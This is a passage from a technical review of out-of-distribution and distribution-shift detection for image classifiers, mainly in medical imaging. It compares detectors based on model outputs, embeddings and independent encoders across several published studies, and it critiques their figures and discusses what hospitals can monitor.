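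### An independent encoder as a filter

Since DINOv2 and the classifier fail on different images, Yang and colleagues combined them in a procedure they call domain filtering.

1. Run frozen DINOv2 on the new image and measure the distance from its vector to the 50th-closest vector among the training images.
2. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same distance for training images, reject the image as coming from another domain.
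3. Otherwise, run an ordinary OOD score on the monitored model's own embedding or outputs.

With the nearest-neighbour score in the last step, the ResNet-50's FPR@95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% on other domains but stayed at about 64% on withheld classes. For the fine-tuned DINOv2 classifier, the filter lowered FPR@95 on other domains from 25.4% to 3.2% but raised it on withheld classes from 61.9% to 65.2%. Yang and colleagues prefer filtering to averaging the two scores because averaging lets the weaker detector degrade the stronger one's results on every image.

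Filtering requires running a second network on each image, and the filter rejects about 1% of ordinary images by design. A hospital that processed 1,000 images a day would have to check about ten false rejections from the filter alone.

The 99th percentile also depends on the oddest training images. The rock collection includes close-ups, whole rock formations and what appears to be a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the threshold so much that the filtered nearest-neighbour detector still had an FPR@95 of 52.5% on other domains. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced this to 27.9%, but the detector then rejected more ordinary rocks.

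Caution about the exact figures is warranted because Yang and colleagues chose detector settings using validation images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs that is also one of the test collections. A hospital wouldn't have advance examples of the unfamiliar images it will receive.

On colon tissue, the filter lowered the ResNet-50's Mahalanobis figure only from 12.5% to 6.9%. Frozen DINOv2 alone scored 0.0% there, so the filter should have rejected nearly every image from another domain and lowered the combined figure to about 1%. The software that combines the two methods may not follow the written procedure.

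DINOv2 might also have seen images like the test images during its training, which would make the task easier. Yang and colleagues added the chest X-rays to check this, since they expected neither X-rays nor colon tissue to be familiar to DINOv2. It separated the two with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. But X-rays and stained tissue look very different, so the result is little evidence of whether DINOv2 can distinguish one hospital's X-rays from another's.

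### Transferring the missing information during training

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues tried to put some of DINOv2's information into the classifier itself through teacher-guided training, with DINOv2 as the teacher and the classifier as the student.

1. Run frozen DINOv2 on the training images, and compute its average vector for each class and for the whole set.
2. Subtract the overall average from each image's vector, then remove the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder describes how images vary within their classes.
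3. Train the student to classify images as usual, and at the same time train a small extra network to predict this remainder from the student's embedding.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra network. The finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ × (1 − cos(prediction, remainder)).

The cosine equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the second term is zero when the student's embedding contains everything needed to predict the remainder. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1.

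They call the remainder domain information, but subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the training images have in common, including anything that marks them as tissue slides. The student therefore learns how tissue slides differ from one another, and presumably becomes more sensitive to other kinds of image as a side effect.

They tested the method on eight of the Domain Bench data sets, this time including Rock. The table gives the average FPR@95 on other domains.

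| Score | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with teacher | DINOv2 student | DINOv2 student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.31% | 42.18% | 52.47% | 44.41% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 47.73% | 38.92% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 31.87% | 29.99% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 22.30% | 21.46% |

The teacher improved every score for the ResNet-50 student. When the student was also a DINOv2 network, the embedding scores hardly improved. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student already resembling its teacher, but that doesn't explain why the output scores improved by eight or nine points.

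Even with the teacher, the ResNet-50 remained far behind frozen DINOv2 on other domains, where DINOv2's FPR@95 was 1.09% with the Mahalanobis distance. On withheld classes, DINOv2's FPR@95 was 81.21%, higher than the 70.12% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the 59.07% for the one with a teacher. Yang and colleagues consider detecting new classes within a single domain largely unsolved.

The Mahalanobis gain is probably smaller than these averages suggest. On other domains, the paper's figures for the eight data sets average 22.5% before teacher-guided training and 15.6% after, a gain of about 7 points instead of 11.6. On withheld classes, they average 68.4% before and 63.2% after. For the nearest-neighbour score on other domains, the reported averages match the figures for the individual data sets, so its gain of about 12 points is more reliable.

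Results varied widely between data sets. On colon tissue, the Mahalanobis figure for other domains fell from 12.67% to 0.73%. On clothing it fell from 6.34% to 2.66%, but the figure for softmax confidence rose from 19.74% to 53.70%. On garbage and yoga poses, the teacher made the Mahalanobis distance slightly worse. A hospital using this method would have to retest its monitoring score, because better embeddings did not guarantee better outputs.

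Output scores were also more sensitive to λ. On satellite images, the energy score's FPR@95 rose from 10.3% at λ = 1 to 23.1% at λ = 1.5, while the Mahalanobis distance stayed at 1.8%. Classification accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved. It rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks, but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses.

The two papers are not independent evidence, because they come from the same group at the Rochester Institute of Technology and use the same software. Their ResNet-50 baselines for softmax confidence and energy also agree to the first decimal place on colon tissue and satellite images, which suggests that the papers share trained networks. Experiments on shortcuts by a different group do support the advantage of embeddings over outputs.

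### When the unfamiliar image shares the shortcut

Detecting an unfamiliar image is harder when it contains the shortcut feature the classifier relies on. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* using Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds on land or water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on versions in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had a matching background, then tested them on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images such as house numbers and other scenes.

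With the energy score, the classifiers accepted most of the empty landscapes as familiar. They labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as water birds and 80.7% of the land scenes as land birds.

Ming and colleagues define the false-positive rate in the opposite way to Yang and colleagues. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. For the landscapes, this share was 59.9% when the background did not predict the type of bird in training, 74.2% when 70% of backgrounds matched the bird, and 74.4% when 90% did. For iSUN, one of the unrelated collections of scenes, it rose from 19.7% to 43.2% and then 57.4%.

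These figures are averages over four runs that differed a lot. The rise for iSUN is about four times its standard error, but the rise for landscapes, from 59.9% to 74.4%, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a stronger shortcut makes some unrelated images harder to detect, but weaker evidence that it does so for landscapes, which were already hard to detect.

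They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and trained classifiers to tell grey hair from other hair. In the training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men. The unfamiliar images showed bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The classifiers labeled 86.5% of them as grey-haired.

The next table compares the AUROCs of two output scores and two embedding scores. AUROC doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. The Gram score checks whether pairs of features inside the network occur together as they did in training. In the Waterbirds training data, 70% of backgrounds matched the type of bird.

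| Score | Landscapes without birds | Unrelated to birds | Bald men | Unrelated to faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (outputs) | 79.2% | 92.3% | 68.2% | 90.2% |
| Energy (outputs) | 81.0% | 92.5% | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| Mahalanobis (embeddings) | 82.7% | 99.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Gram (embeddings) | 87.3% | 99.7% | 68.6% | 99.0% |

Embedding scores detected unrelated images almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.8% of the images unrelated to birds, compared with 47.5% for softmax confidence. This agrees with the Domain Bench results, even though Waterbirds involves a different task and network.

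For images that shared the shortcut, the Mahalanobis distance was only one or two points better than the energy score. The Gram score had the highest AUROC on landscapes but was almost as bad as softmax confidence on bald men. Handwritten digits whose colour served as the shortcut were easier. Softmax confidence accepted 43.0% of unfamiliar images that shared the colour, the Mahalanobis distance 15.0%, and the Gram score 4.3%.

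A plot of the CelebA embeddings is consistent with these results. Images of house numbers formed a separate cluster, while images of bald men lay between the clusters for grey and other hair and partly overlapped them. The embedding thus contained some information about missing hair, but not enough to separate every bald man from the people in the training set.

Ming and colleagues didn't test an encoder separate from the classifier on these images. Frozen DINOv2 might do no better on the landscapes, since a water scene without a bird looks much like one with a small bird in it. It succeeded on Domain Bench, where the images differ from the training data in almost every respect.

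### Why the classifier stays confident

Ming and colleagues explain the high confidence with a simple model. Each image has a bird signal, which describes the animal, and a background signal. In the training data, both are normally distributed around an average that depends on the class. The best linear classifier adds the evidence from the two signals. If the classes are equally common and the image contains no evidence about the bird, the classifier's probability for "water bird" is

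1 / (1 + exp(−2β*s*)),

where *s* is the background signal and β measures how strongly it predicts the class in training. To reach any confidence *c*, the background signal only has to equal

*s* = (1 / 2β) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Suppose that β is 1 and that *s* averages 1 among water birds and −1 among land birds, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Then a landscape without a bird gets 95% confidence when *s* reaches 1.47. About 32% of the backgrounds behind water birds exceed that value, so such a landscape need not be extreme.

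The theorem proves that confident errors exist, but not how often they occur. Their frequency depends on how much the classifier uses the bird as well as the background. If the two signals are equally strong, a typical water bird on water has log-odds of 4 in favour of "water bird", and an empty water scene has 2. The outputs then differ on average, though they overlap heavily. If the classifier uses only the background, as the pneumonia model used only the scanner mark, both have log-odds of 2, and no output score can separate them.

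The argument also explains why unrelated images are easier to detect. A classifier's logits depend on the features it learned to use, and an image with neither a bird nor a familiar background usually provides little evidence for either class. But the classifier has no logit for a boat, so if a boat appears on water, the logits respond to the water and cannot indicate that the boat is new.

Even without shortcuts, low confidence is an imperfect sign that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can be undecided about an ordinary photograph of a bird half hidden by reeds, even if the training set contains many like it. An output score measures how clearly an image favours one known class over another, not whether the image comes from the training distribution.

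Ming and colleagues also prove that training methods designed to remove a shortcut can fail to do so. These methods use data from several environments to find features that predict the label equally well in all of them. If there are at least as many background features as environments, and the environments' average backgrounds are linearly independent, some combination of background features always meets this requirement. A classifier that uses this combination can have a lower error than one that uses only the bird. They tested several of these methods, and the detection results were consistent with the theory.

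### Removing the shortcut from the model

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat this as a training problem. They note that detectors based on outputs or embeddings struggle with unfamiliar inputs that share a background or another "nuisance" with the training data.

Their remedy replaces the ordinary classifier with one trained by Nuisance-Randomized Distillation. The method approximates a distribution in which the nuisance no longer predicts the label. For example, if 90% of water birds and 90% of land birds had matching backgrounds, giving each mismatched image nine times the weight of a matched one would break the correlation. The method also requires the embedding to be independent of the nuisance under this distribution, both overall and within each class.

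Zhang and Ranganath report that output scores and embedding scores both performed substantially better with the new classifier. The improvement also appeared where detectors based on other methods for generalizing across domains did not improve, which fits the theoretical result of Ming and colleagues. The remedy depends on knowing what the nuisance is, so a hospital that has not noticed the scanner mark cannot use it to make the embedding independent of that mark.

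*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses shortcuts that nobody has identified. The method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the prototypes, the points in embedding space that represent each class, to reduce the influence of shortcut features. It needs no additional data, but it relies on the network's existing embeddings, so it cannot recover a feature that the network has lost.

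Yang and colleagues' teacher-guided training adds information to the embedding that classification does not need. Zhang and Ranganath do almost the reverse and remove information about the background. Both approaches can help because they address different inputs. When an unfamiliar animal appears on a familiar background, the background makes the image look ordinary, and an embedding that ignores it gives more weight to the animal. When the whole image comes from another domain, its background and texture are useful evidence that it is unfamiliar.

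Removing background information from the embedding can also make a detector that monitors batches miss some shifts. Suppose the embedding's distribution within each class no longer depends on the background. If most birds then begin to appear on land but the mix of species stays the same, the distribution of embeddings does not change, so the detector misses a shift that an ordinary embedding might have revealed. This is mostly harmless for this classifier, whose predictions no longer depend on the background, but the detector could not warn the operators of another system that does use the background.

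### From single images to batches

A score that is poor at judging single images can still give a powerful batch test. The Mann-Whitney test, a standard rank test, compares the estimated AUROC with 0.5, the value for guessing. With 50 old and 50 new images and no shift, the estimate varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 for landscapes without birds. For a batch of only such landscapes, the estimate would be about five standard deviations above 0.5, and the test would almost certainly detect the shift.

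A batch test can use even a score that does worse than chance at flagging single inputs. On colon tissue, the Mahalanobis distance in frozen DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.29 and an FPR@95 of 100% for withheld tissue types. On average, the withheld tissue looked more typical than the training tissue. But a two-sided rank test responds to a difference in either direction, and 0.29 is as far from 0.5 as 0.71, so the test would probably detect the change with 50 images in each batch.

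In the same example, the failed score does not prove that the features lack the relevant information. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of information about tissue type in DINOv2 features. Yet on the same data set, the nearest-neighbour score in frozen DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.73. Even the Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.29 is evidence of some information, because features without any would give 0.5 on average.

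Testing images in batches helps much less when few of them are unfamiliar. If 5% of a batch consists of landscapes without birds, the AUROC for the whole batch falls from 0.79 to about 0.51, and the rank test needs roughly 6,000 images in each batch for 80% power. A better score for single images greatly reduces the number needed. In an experiment by Ming and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 5% of familiar images and 99.2% of images unrelated to birds. If 5% of a batch were unrelated images, the share of flagged images would rise from 5% to 9.7%, and a test on that share would need only about 480 images in each batch.

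A monitor's sensitivity also depends on how it summarizes the classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier has been predicting water birds for half its images, and then receives a batch with equal numbers of land and water scenes, none containing birds. At the rates that Ming and colleagues report, it would predict water birds for 56.6% of the batch. The classifier should not label any of these images, but its errors on land and water scenes largely cancel in the class counts. A test on the predicted classes would therefore need about 900 images in each batch to detect the change with 80% power, whereas a rank test on softmax confidence would need a few dozen at most.

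A detector that does well on single images may still miss the shifts that matter most in practice. A new scanner may alter every image slightly, a much smaller change than replacing a tissue slide with a house number. Some harmful shifts contain no unfamiliar images, as when mismatched backgrounds become more common among the birds, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag nothing.

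## Experiments and records from medical imaging

Hospital archives usually record the scanner, the patient's sex and a diagnosis for each image, so researchers can assemble batches of real images in which one of these has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London built such batches for the most direct comparison yet of a monitored model's outputs, its embeddings and independent encoders.

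### Batches with different patients and scanners

They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on three kinds of image:

- chest X-rays from two collections, RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest, to detect pneumonia;
- mammograms from EMBED, a US collection that covers six scanners, to grade breast density on a four-step scale;
- retinal photographs from three public collections, to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina) serious enough for a referral.

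They created shifts by drawing batches with more or less disease, a different share of women, or a different mix of scanners. For the retinal photographs, they varied the mix of the three source collections, which differ in quality and include pictures taken with phones. A batch had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 mammography exams of four images each. The reference set had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams.

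The output-based detector was BBSD with KS tests. The embedding tests all used MMD, on five versions of the same ResNet-50 architecture:

- a network with random weights;
- the monitored model itself;
- a classifier trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and their labels;
- a self-supervised encoder trained on the same photographs without labels;
- a self-supervised encoder trained on the same kind of scan that the monitored model receives.

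When the disease rate changed, BBSD detected more shifts than any embedding test. Even with 1,000 images, the embedding tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. A rise in pneumonia directly changes a pneumonia model's predictions, which BBSD tests. Most of the variation between X-rays comes from anatomy, posture and equipment, so a few more sick patients probably change the embeddings very little.

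The ranking reversed when the patients or scanners changed. BBSD detected fewer than 5% of the changes in sex among chest X-ray patients. The self-supervised encoders detected 85% of them on average with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. In mammography with 250 exams, BBSD detected 25% of the scanner changes, while every encoder except the random one detected at least 80%.

With two classes, the Bonferroni correction lowers the false-alarm rate to about 2.5%, so a detector blind to the shift would raise an alarm less than 5% of the time. BBSD's rate was also below 5%, about what it would have been if the share of women had stayed the same.

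The 25% for mammography may overstate BBSD's performance, because its false-alarm rate on those images was somewhat above 5%. A likely cause of the extra false alarms is that the four images of one exam get similar predictions, but a standard KS test counts them as four independent observations. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the very uneven class sizes, which can make small batches differ by chance. This explanation is less likely because a KS test already allows for chance differences.

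### What the missed sex shifts mean

In one of the RSNA experiments, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%. Neither the monitored model's embeddings nor the ImageNet classifier's revealed this change, even in large batches.

The ImageNet classifier's failure complicates the explanation, because that network had never learned anything about pneumonia and was therefore independent of the monitored model. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder had the same architecture and was trained on the same photographs without their labels, yet it was much better at detecting changes in the sex distribution of patients. Sensitivity thus seems to depend on whether an encoder was trained with labels, even if those labels were the names of animals and household objects. On PadChest and EMBED, the self-supervised ImageNet encoder sometimes beat the one trained on medical scans, especially for subtle shifts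 and small batches.

The result also does not prove that the pneumonia model's embeddings lack information about sex. The compression to 32 principal components before each MMD test may have removed it, as the results of Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest. A decoder trained to predict sex from the full embedding could show whether the information was there, but the comparison did not include one.

A hospital that records each patient's sex can detect this shift without an encoder by comparing the share of women directly. With 2,000 reference patients and only 100 new ones, it would detect a fall from 44% to 25% about 98% of the time. Encoders are useful for changes that nobody records, such as a new scanner setting.

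Roschewitz and colleagues report how often each detector raised an alarm, but not how accurate the classifiers were on the shifted batches. Their experiments therefore show that BBSD missed shifts, but not whether any of those shifts reduced accuracy. If a pneumonia model works equally well for men and women, a change in the share of women does not make it less accurate, and a hospital would prefer not to get an alarm.

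### A test that combines outputs and an encoder

Since outputs and self-supervised embeddings reveal different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them in a detector called Duo. It runs one KS test on the model's outputs for each of its *C* classes and one MMD test on embeddings from a self-supervised encoder. It raises an alarm if the smallest of the *C* + 1 p-values is below 0.05/(*C* + 1), or about 0.017 for a two-class pneumonia model. With 1,000 images, Duo detected nearly every shift in every collection more than 80% of the time.

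They then used the same two signals to work out what kind of shift had occurred.

1. Estimate the new class frequencies from the model's probabilities, using a method designed for label shift.
2. Resample the reference set so that it has those frequencies.
3. Compare the encoder's embeddings of the resampled reference set with those of the new batch. If they no longer differ significantly, the cause is prevalence shift.
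4. If they still differ, covariate shift is present, and the remaining question is whether prevalence has changed too. Run the output test again. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, the shift is a mixture of both kinds. Otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

With 1,000 images, this procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts. For scanner changes (and changes of source collection in the retinal images), it was right in 89% of cases with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. It was less accurate on mixed shifts, averaging 85% with 1,000 images, and on PadChest it recognized only 75% of the batches in which both sex and prevalence had changed.

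The distinction matters because a team can often correct for a change in prevalence by adjusting the model's probabilities, but the same adjustment can make the predictions worse if the cause is a new scanner. The procedure can't tell a new scanner from a new patient population, since both count as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding hospital metadata to distinguish them.

The first step also relies on the monitored model's outputs, so it has the same blind spot as BBSD. In the earlier scanner example, where pneumonia became rarer but the outputs stayed the same, a good encoder would still raise an alarm. But the procedure would diagnose only covariate shift and miss the change in prevalence.

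### A study with the opposite ranking

In the 2019 benchmark *Failing Loudly*, KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared KS tests on the model's outputs, a domain classifier and an MMD test, using 130,486 retinal photographs from clinics in California. The model was a ResNet-50 that graded diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. MMD was again weaker than the other two methods.

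The domain classifier performed best overall. With 500 training images from each side and batches of 500, it detected every shift towards lower image quality and every shift towards patients with other eye diseases. The output test and MMD matched it on the disease shifts, but MMD did badly on image quality, detecting 42% of the quality shifts with 1,000 training images and batches of 500, while the domain classifier detected 100%.

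This conflicts less with the Imperial College results than it seems to, because the two groups used MMD differently. Roschewitz and colleagues took embeddings from an encoder already trained on a large set of images. Koch and colleagues trained a new network for each comparison to find features on which the old and new images differed most. They suspect this kind of training is harder to get right than training an ordinary classifier. They also shrank the images for MMD from 512 to 96 pixels across to save memory, but this was not the main problem, since a domain classifier that used the smaller images still detected 98% of the quality shifts.

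The shifts differed too. Other eye diseases change what a retinopathy model predicts, so an output test has a change to detect. Sex is much harder to find in a retinal photograph, where human experts can't see it, than in a chest X-ray. Only the domain classifier detected a change to an all-female batch, and it needed 30,000 training images from each distribution to reach a detection rate of 79%. A clinic that took 100 photographs a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000.

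On the point that matters most here, the two groups agree: tests on the monitored model's outputs did not detect changes in sex.

Koch and colleagues also report the model's accuracy for each patient group, so readers can check whether the missed shifts would have mattered. The output test missed the shift to only women and the shift to only Latin American patients. Neither would have done much damage, because the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with referable disease that it caught) was 66% for all patients, 66% for women and 67% for Latin American patients. The shift towards other eye diseases, which the output test did detect, lowered the accuracy of the five-step grading from 87% to 84% and raised sensitivity to 82%.

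These cases support the usual defence of output-based detectors, that they ignore shifts that don't harm the model's performance, but they don't settle the matter. Lower image quality also reduced grading accuracy to 84%, and the domain classifier was the better detector of that shift. Some subgroups fared much worse than average. Sensitivity was only 50% for Native American patients, although that figure comes from 261 test images.

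### When the embeddings move and the predictions do not

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, measured alarms and harm in the same experiment. They applied two public chest X-ray classifiers, each with a 1,024-number embedding, to X-rays from a collection that neither had trained on. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, adding noise or covering the centre, and compared batches of 200 images.

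An MMD test on the models' own embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for the same kind of test on five of the outputs. On unaltered images, each test raised at most two false alarms in 30 for either classifier. So the embeddings contained a lot of information about the images that was missing from the outputs. The five outputs also tended to rise and fall together. In one classifier, 94% of their variance lay along a single direction, so they gave the test little more information than a single number would.

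The 97% result does not contradict the failure of task-model embeddings to detect changes in the share of women, because the alterations were artificial and the comparison included no self-supervised encoder. Blur and noise affect the whole image, whereas a change in the share of women leaves each image looking ordinary.

Badea and colleagues then changed the embeddings directly, but only in directions that do not affect the last layer's output. The layer had 18 outputs, seven of them inactive, which left 1,013 independent directions of this kind. The embedding test detected all six changes, while the output test detected none. Prediction accuracy did not change.

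The reverse happened in a follow-up with two other networks, where they made the smallest change to the embeddings that would raise every output by a fixed amount. The four larger changes made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and the output test detected all four. The embedding test detected none of them because the embeddings moved too little compared with their normal spread.

Badea and colleagues measured harm as the rise in Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). To find out which signal best reflected harm, they fitted a simple formula to predict this rise from each signal, then tested it on kinds of alteration not used in the fitting, with the other classifier. The change in the average predicted probabilities gave a typical error of 0.007. The embedding signals gave errors of 0.015 to 0.016, no better than guessing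 the average harm every time.

The signals ranked differently for other kinds of harm. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The embedding test predicted changes in AUROC best, and the average probabilities did worse than the simple guess. This second analysis was exploratory, and both original classifiers failed the quality threshold the researchers had set in advance. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any claim that one signal tracks "performance" in general.

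### The arrival of COVID-19

Studies of real shifts are rarer in this literature than studies that resample archived images. The clearest example is *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. In March 2020, COVID-19 brought a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs. Patients with other illnesses also stayed away, so the whole mix of images changed.

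Kore and colleagues monitored a model that outputs probabilities for 14 findings. They joined these probabilities to a 512-number code from an autoencoder trained on several public X-ray collections, then used a single MMD test to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

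The shift was not necessarily harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the model was useful for the new patients. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write those reports. The published result for this period is for the combined test, so it doesn't show whether the outputs alone would have been enough.

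In further experiments, they replaced between 5% and 50% of a batch with patients from one group. The output test was nearly as sensitive as the combined test, and the autoencoder added little. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, but several things could explain the difference. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the image, which may be a poor way to find the features that separate groups of patients. The model's 14 outputs describe an X-ray in more detail than a single probability of pneumonia. The groups also included inpatients and people in intensive care, who are sicker than average, and this would change the predictions of any diagnostic model.

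Changes in the sex ratio were again hard to detect. With 500 images, the combined test never came close to raising an alarm. With 4,000, it raised one only when men had replaced 40% of the patients in the batch. If half of the original patients were men, that raises their share to 70%, a change about as large as the fall from 44% to 25% women. Roschewitz and colleagues needed at most 1,000 images to detect changes in the sex ratio reliably with self-supervised encoders.

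The test also seemed more sensitive to shifts in some age groups than in others. It detected a batch with 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% extra to detect a shift towards patients over 65. Kore and colleagues worry that such differences could leave some groups less well protected. Part of the gap, however, comes from the groups' different starting shares. Young adults were 6% of the patients, so the extra 5% nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. People over 65 already made up 62%, and the extra 30% raised their share only to 73%.

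Shift detection can be useful even when a hospital has labels. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once its patient mix. If the mix reverses, the monthly check still gives 89%, but the real accuracy is 81%. If a detector flagged the change in patients, the hospital would know to change whom it checks.

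### Patient records from seven hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that used patient records instead of images to predict which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. The data covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers replayed past records in order, as if the monitor had been running at the time.

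They first compared several detectors on artificial shifts, made by adding noise or swapping features, and chose an MMD test on the model's outputs. That choice may not suit natural shifts that leave the outputs unchanged. On the real records, the MMD test detected differences between age groups, between types of hospital, and after changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. It found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, evidently because the long window diluted a short event. A rolling two-week window revealed a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

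The detector found no shift for sex, where the model performed equally well for men and women. It also found none when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which measures heart damage, with a more sensitive one. The new test presumably changed the model's inputs, but the outputs did not change enough for the detector to flag a shift. Subasri and colleagues report how much accuracy fell for the shifts that their detector identified. The same figures for the shifts it did not identify would be needed to tell whether it missed any harmful ones.

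They also found that during the pandemic, retraining the model after each alarm worked better than leaving it unchanged. The size of the benefit is doubtful. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44, which would mean that the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. But its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses they describe.

### Signals that hospitals can monitor

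Very simple image statistics can compete with deep networks at detecting unfamiliar scans when those scans look different overall. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this on chest CT and brain MRI scans, with models that outline tumours and similar growths. The unfamiliar scans came from other scanners, patient groups or body parts, or had artificial defects such as the ghost images that appear when a patient moves.

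Their own method ignores the model.

1. Bring all scans to the same resolution and brightness scale.
2. Count how many points in the scan fall into each range of brightness.
3. Compress this histogram with principal component analysis.
4. Measure its Mahalanobis distance from the histograms of the training scans.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary scans, the histogram method accepted 25% of unfamiliar ones on average. The best deep method designed for this kind of task accepted 31%. General-purpose methods, including several based on the model's own uncertainty, accepted 59% to 84%. In several tests, the histogram method accepted no unfamiliar scans. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) describes an earlier version of the method, which came second in one track of an international competition.

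Vasiliuk and colleagues based the method on the idea that a network's early layers hold the most information about where an image comes from, and that the image itself should hold even more. The results fit that idea, as did those for colon tissue, where the classifier's outputs were poor at recognizing images from other domains. But a histogram can't replace an encoder, because it records the brightness of points but not their positions. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a related histogram detector that can find only uniform patches.

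*CheXstray* (2022), by Merkow and colleagues, describes a system for chest X-rays that combines patient demographics, the technical data stored with each image, and image features from a variational autoencoder into one measure of drift. In their tests, this measure agreed with the model's actual performance. A single number is convenient for a busy department, but someone still has to look at the separate parts to find out what changed.

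Guidance on what to monitor tends to be general. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI models, recommends tracking changes in predicted risks, confidence and input statistics, and regularly checking the model against new labeled cases. It also recommends checking subgroups separately, because stable average performance can hide a decline in a small group of patients.

Koch and colleagues explain that Articles 83 to 86 of the European Medical Device Regulation require manufacturers to monitor a device's safety and performance for as long as it is in use, and to correct and document problems. The manufacturer may choose which statistical signal to use. They propose that an alarm from a shift detector should start an investigation into what changed, whether the device still serves its intended use, and whether its accuracy could have fallen. Many alarms would lead to no further action,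 because not every shift needs a correction.

Badea and colleagues similarly recommend that an alarm from the embeddings alone should lead staff to check the scanner settings and the source of the images. Withdrawing or recalibrating the model should require further evidence, from its outputs or from labels that arrive later. They also advise checking that each output works before monitoring it. Seven of the 18 outputs in their public classifiers, including those for nodules and hernias, were effectively constant, so a Bonferroni correction over all 18 would make the alarm threshold stricter for no benefit.

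Some failures cannot be seen in the images. Badea and colleagues cite recent experience with 17 algorithms used in radiology, where problems also arose from how scans reached the software and how staff used it. If a network fault stops scans from reaching a model, a detector that compares scans has nothing to compare, so the hospital needs to count how many arrive each day.

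## The limits of detectors independent of the model

A detector that runs on raw inputs or on a separately trained encoder does not inherit the monitored model's blind spots. But it must check many more features for changes, and most of those features do not affect the model's accuracy. A separate encoder also has its own blind spots.

### The cost of watching many features

Suppose the share of X-rays that show a particular sign falls from 50% to 20%, and a hospital compares 100 old images with 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

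√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.064,

so a fall of 0.30 is about 4.7 standard errors. A single test at the 5% level requires only 1.96, and it detects the fall more than 99% of the time.

If the detector tests 10,000 features and only this one changes, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.000005, or a difference of about 4.6 standard errors. The measured difference varies around 4.7 standard errors from batch to batch, so it exceeds this threshold only about 55% of the time. A fairly small amount of extra data solves this problem. With about 220 images in each batch, the power returns to 99%, and with a million features, 280 images would be enough.

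The calculation assumes that one of the features records the sign directly, but a single pixel rarely does. A patch of pneumonia appears in a different place in each X-ray, so the distribution of any single pixel may hardly change when such patches disappear from the data. Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features occur together, as in the scanner example.

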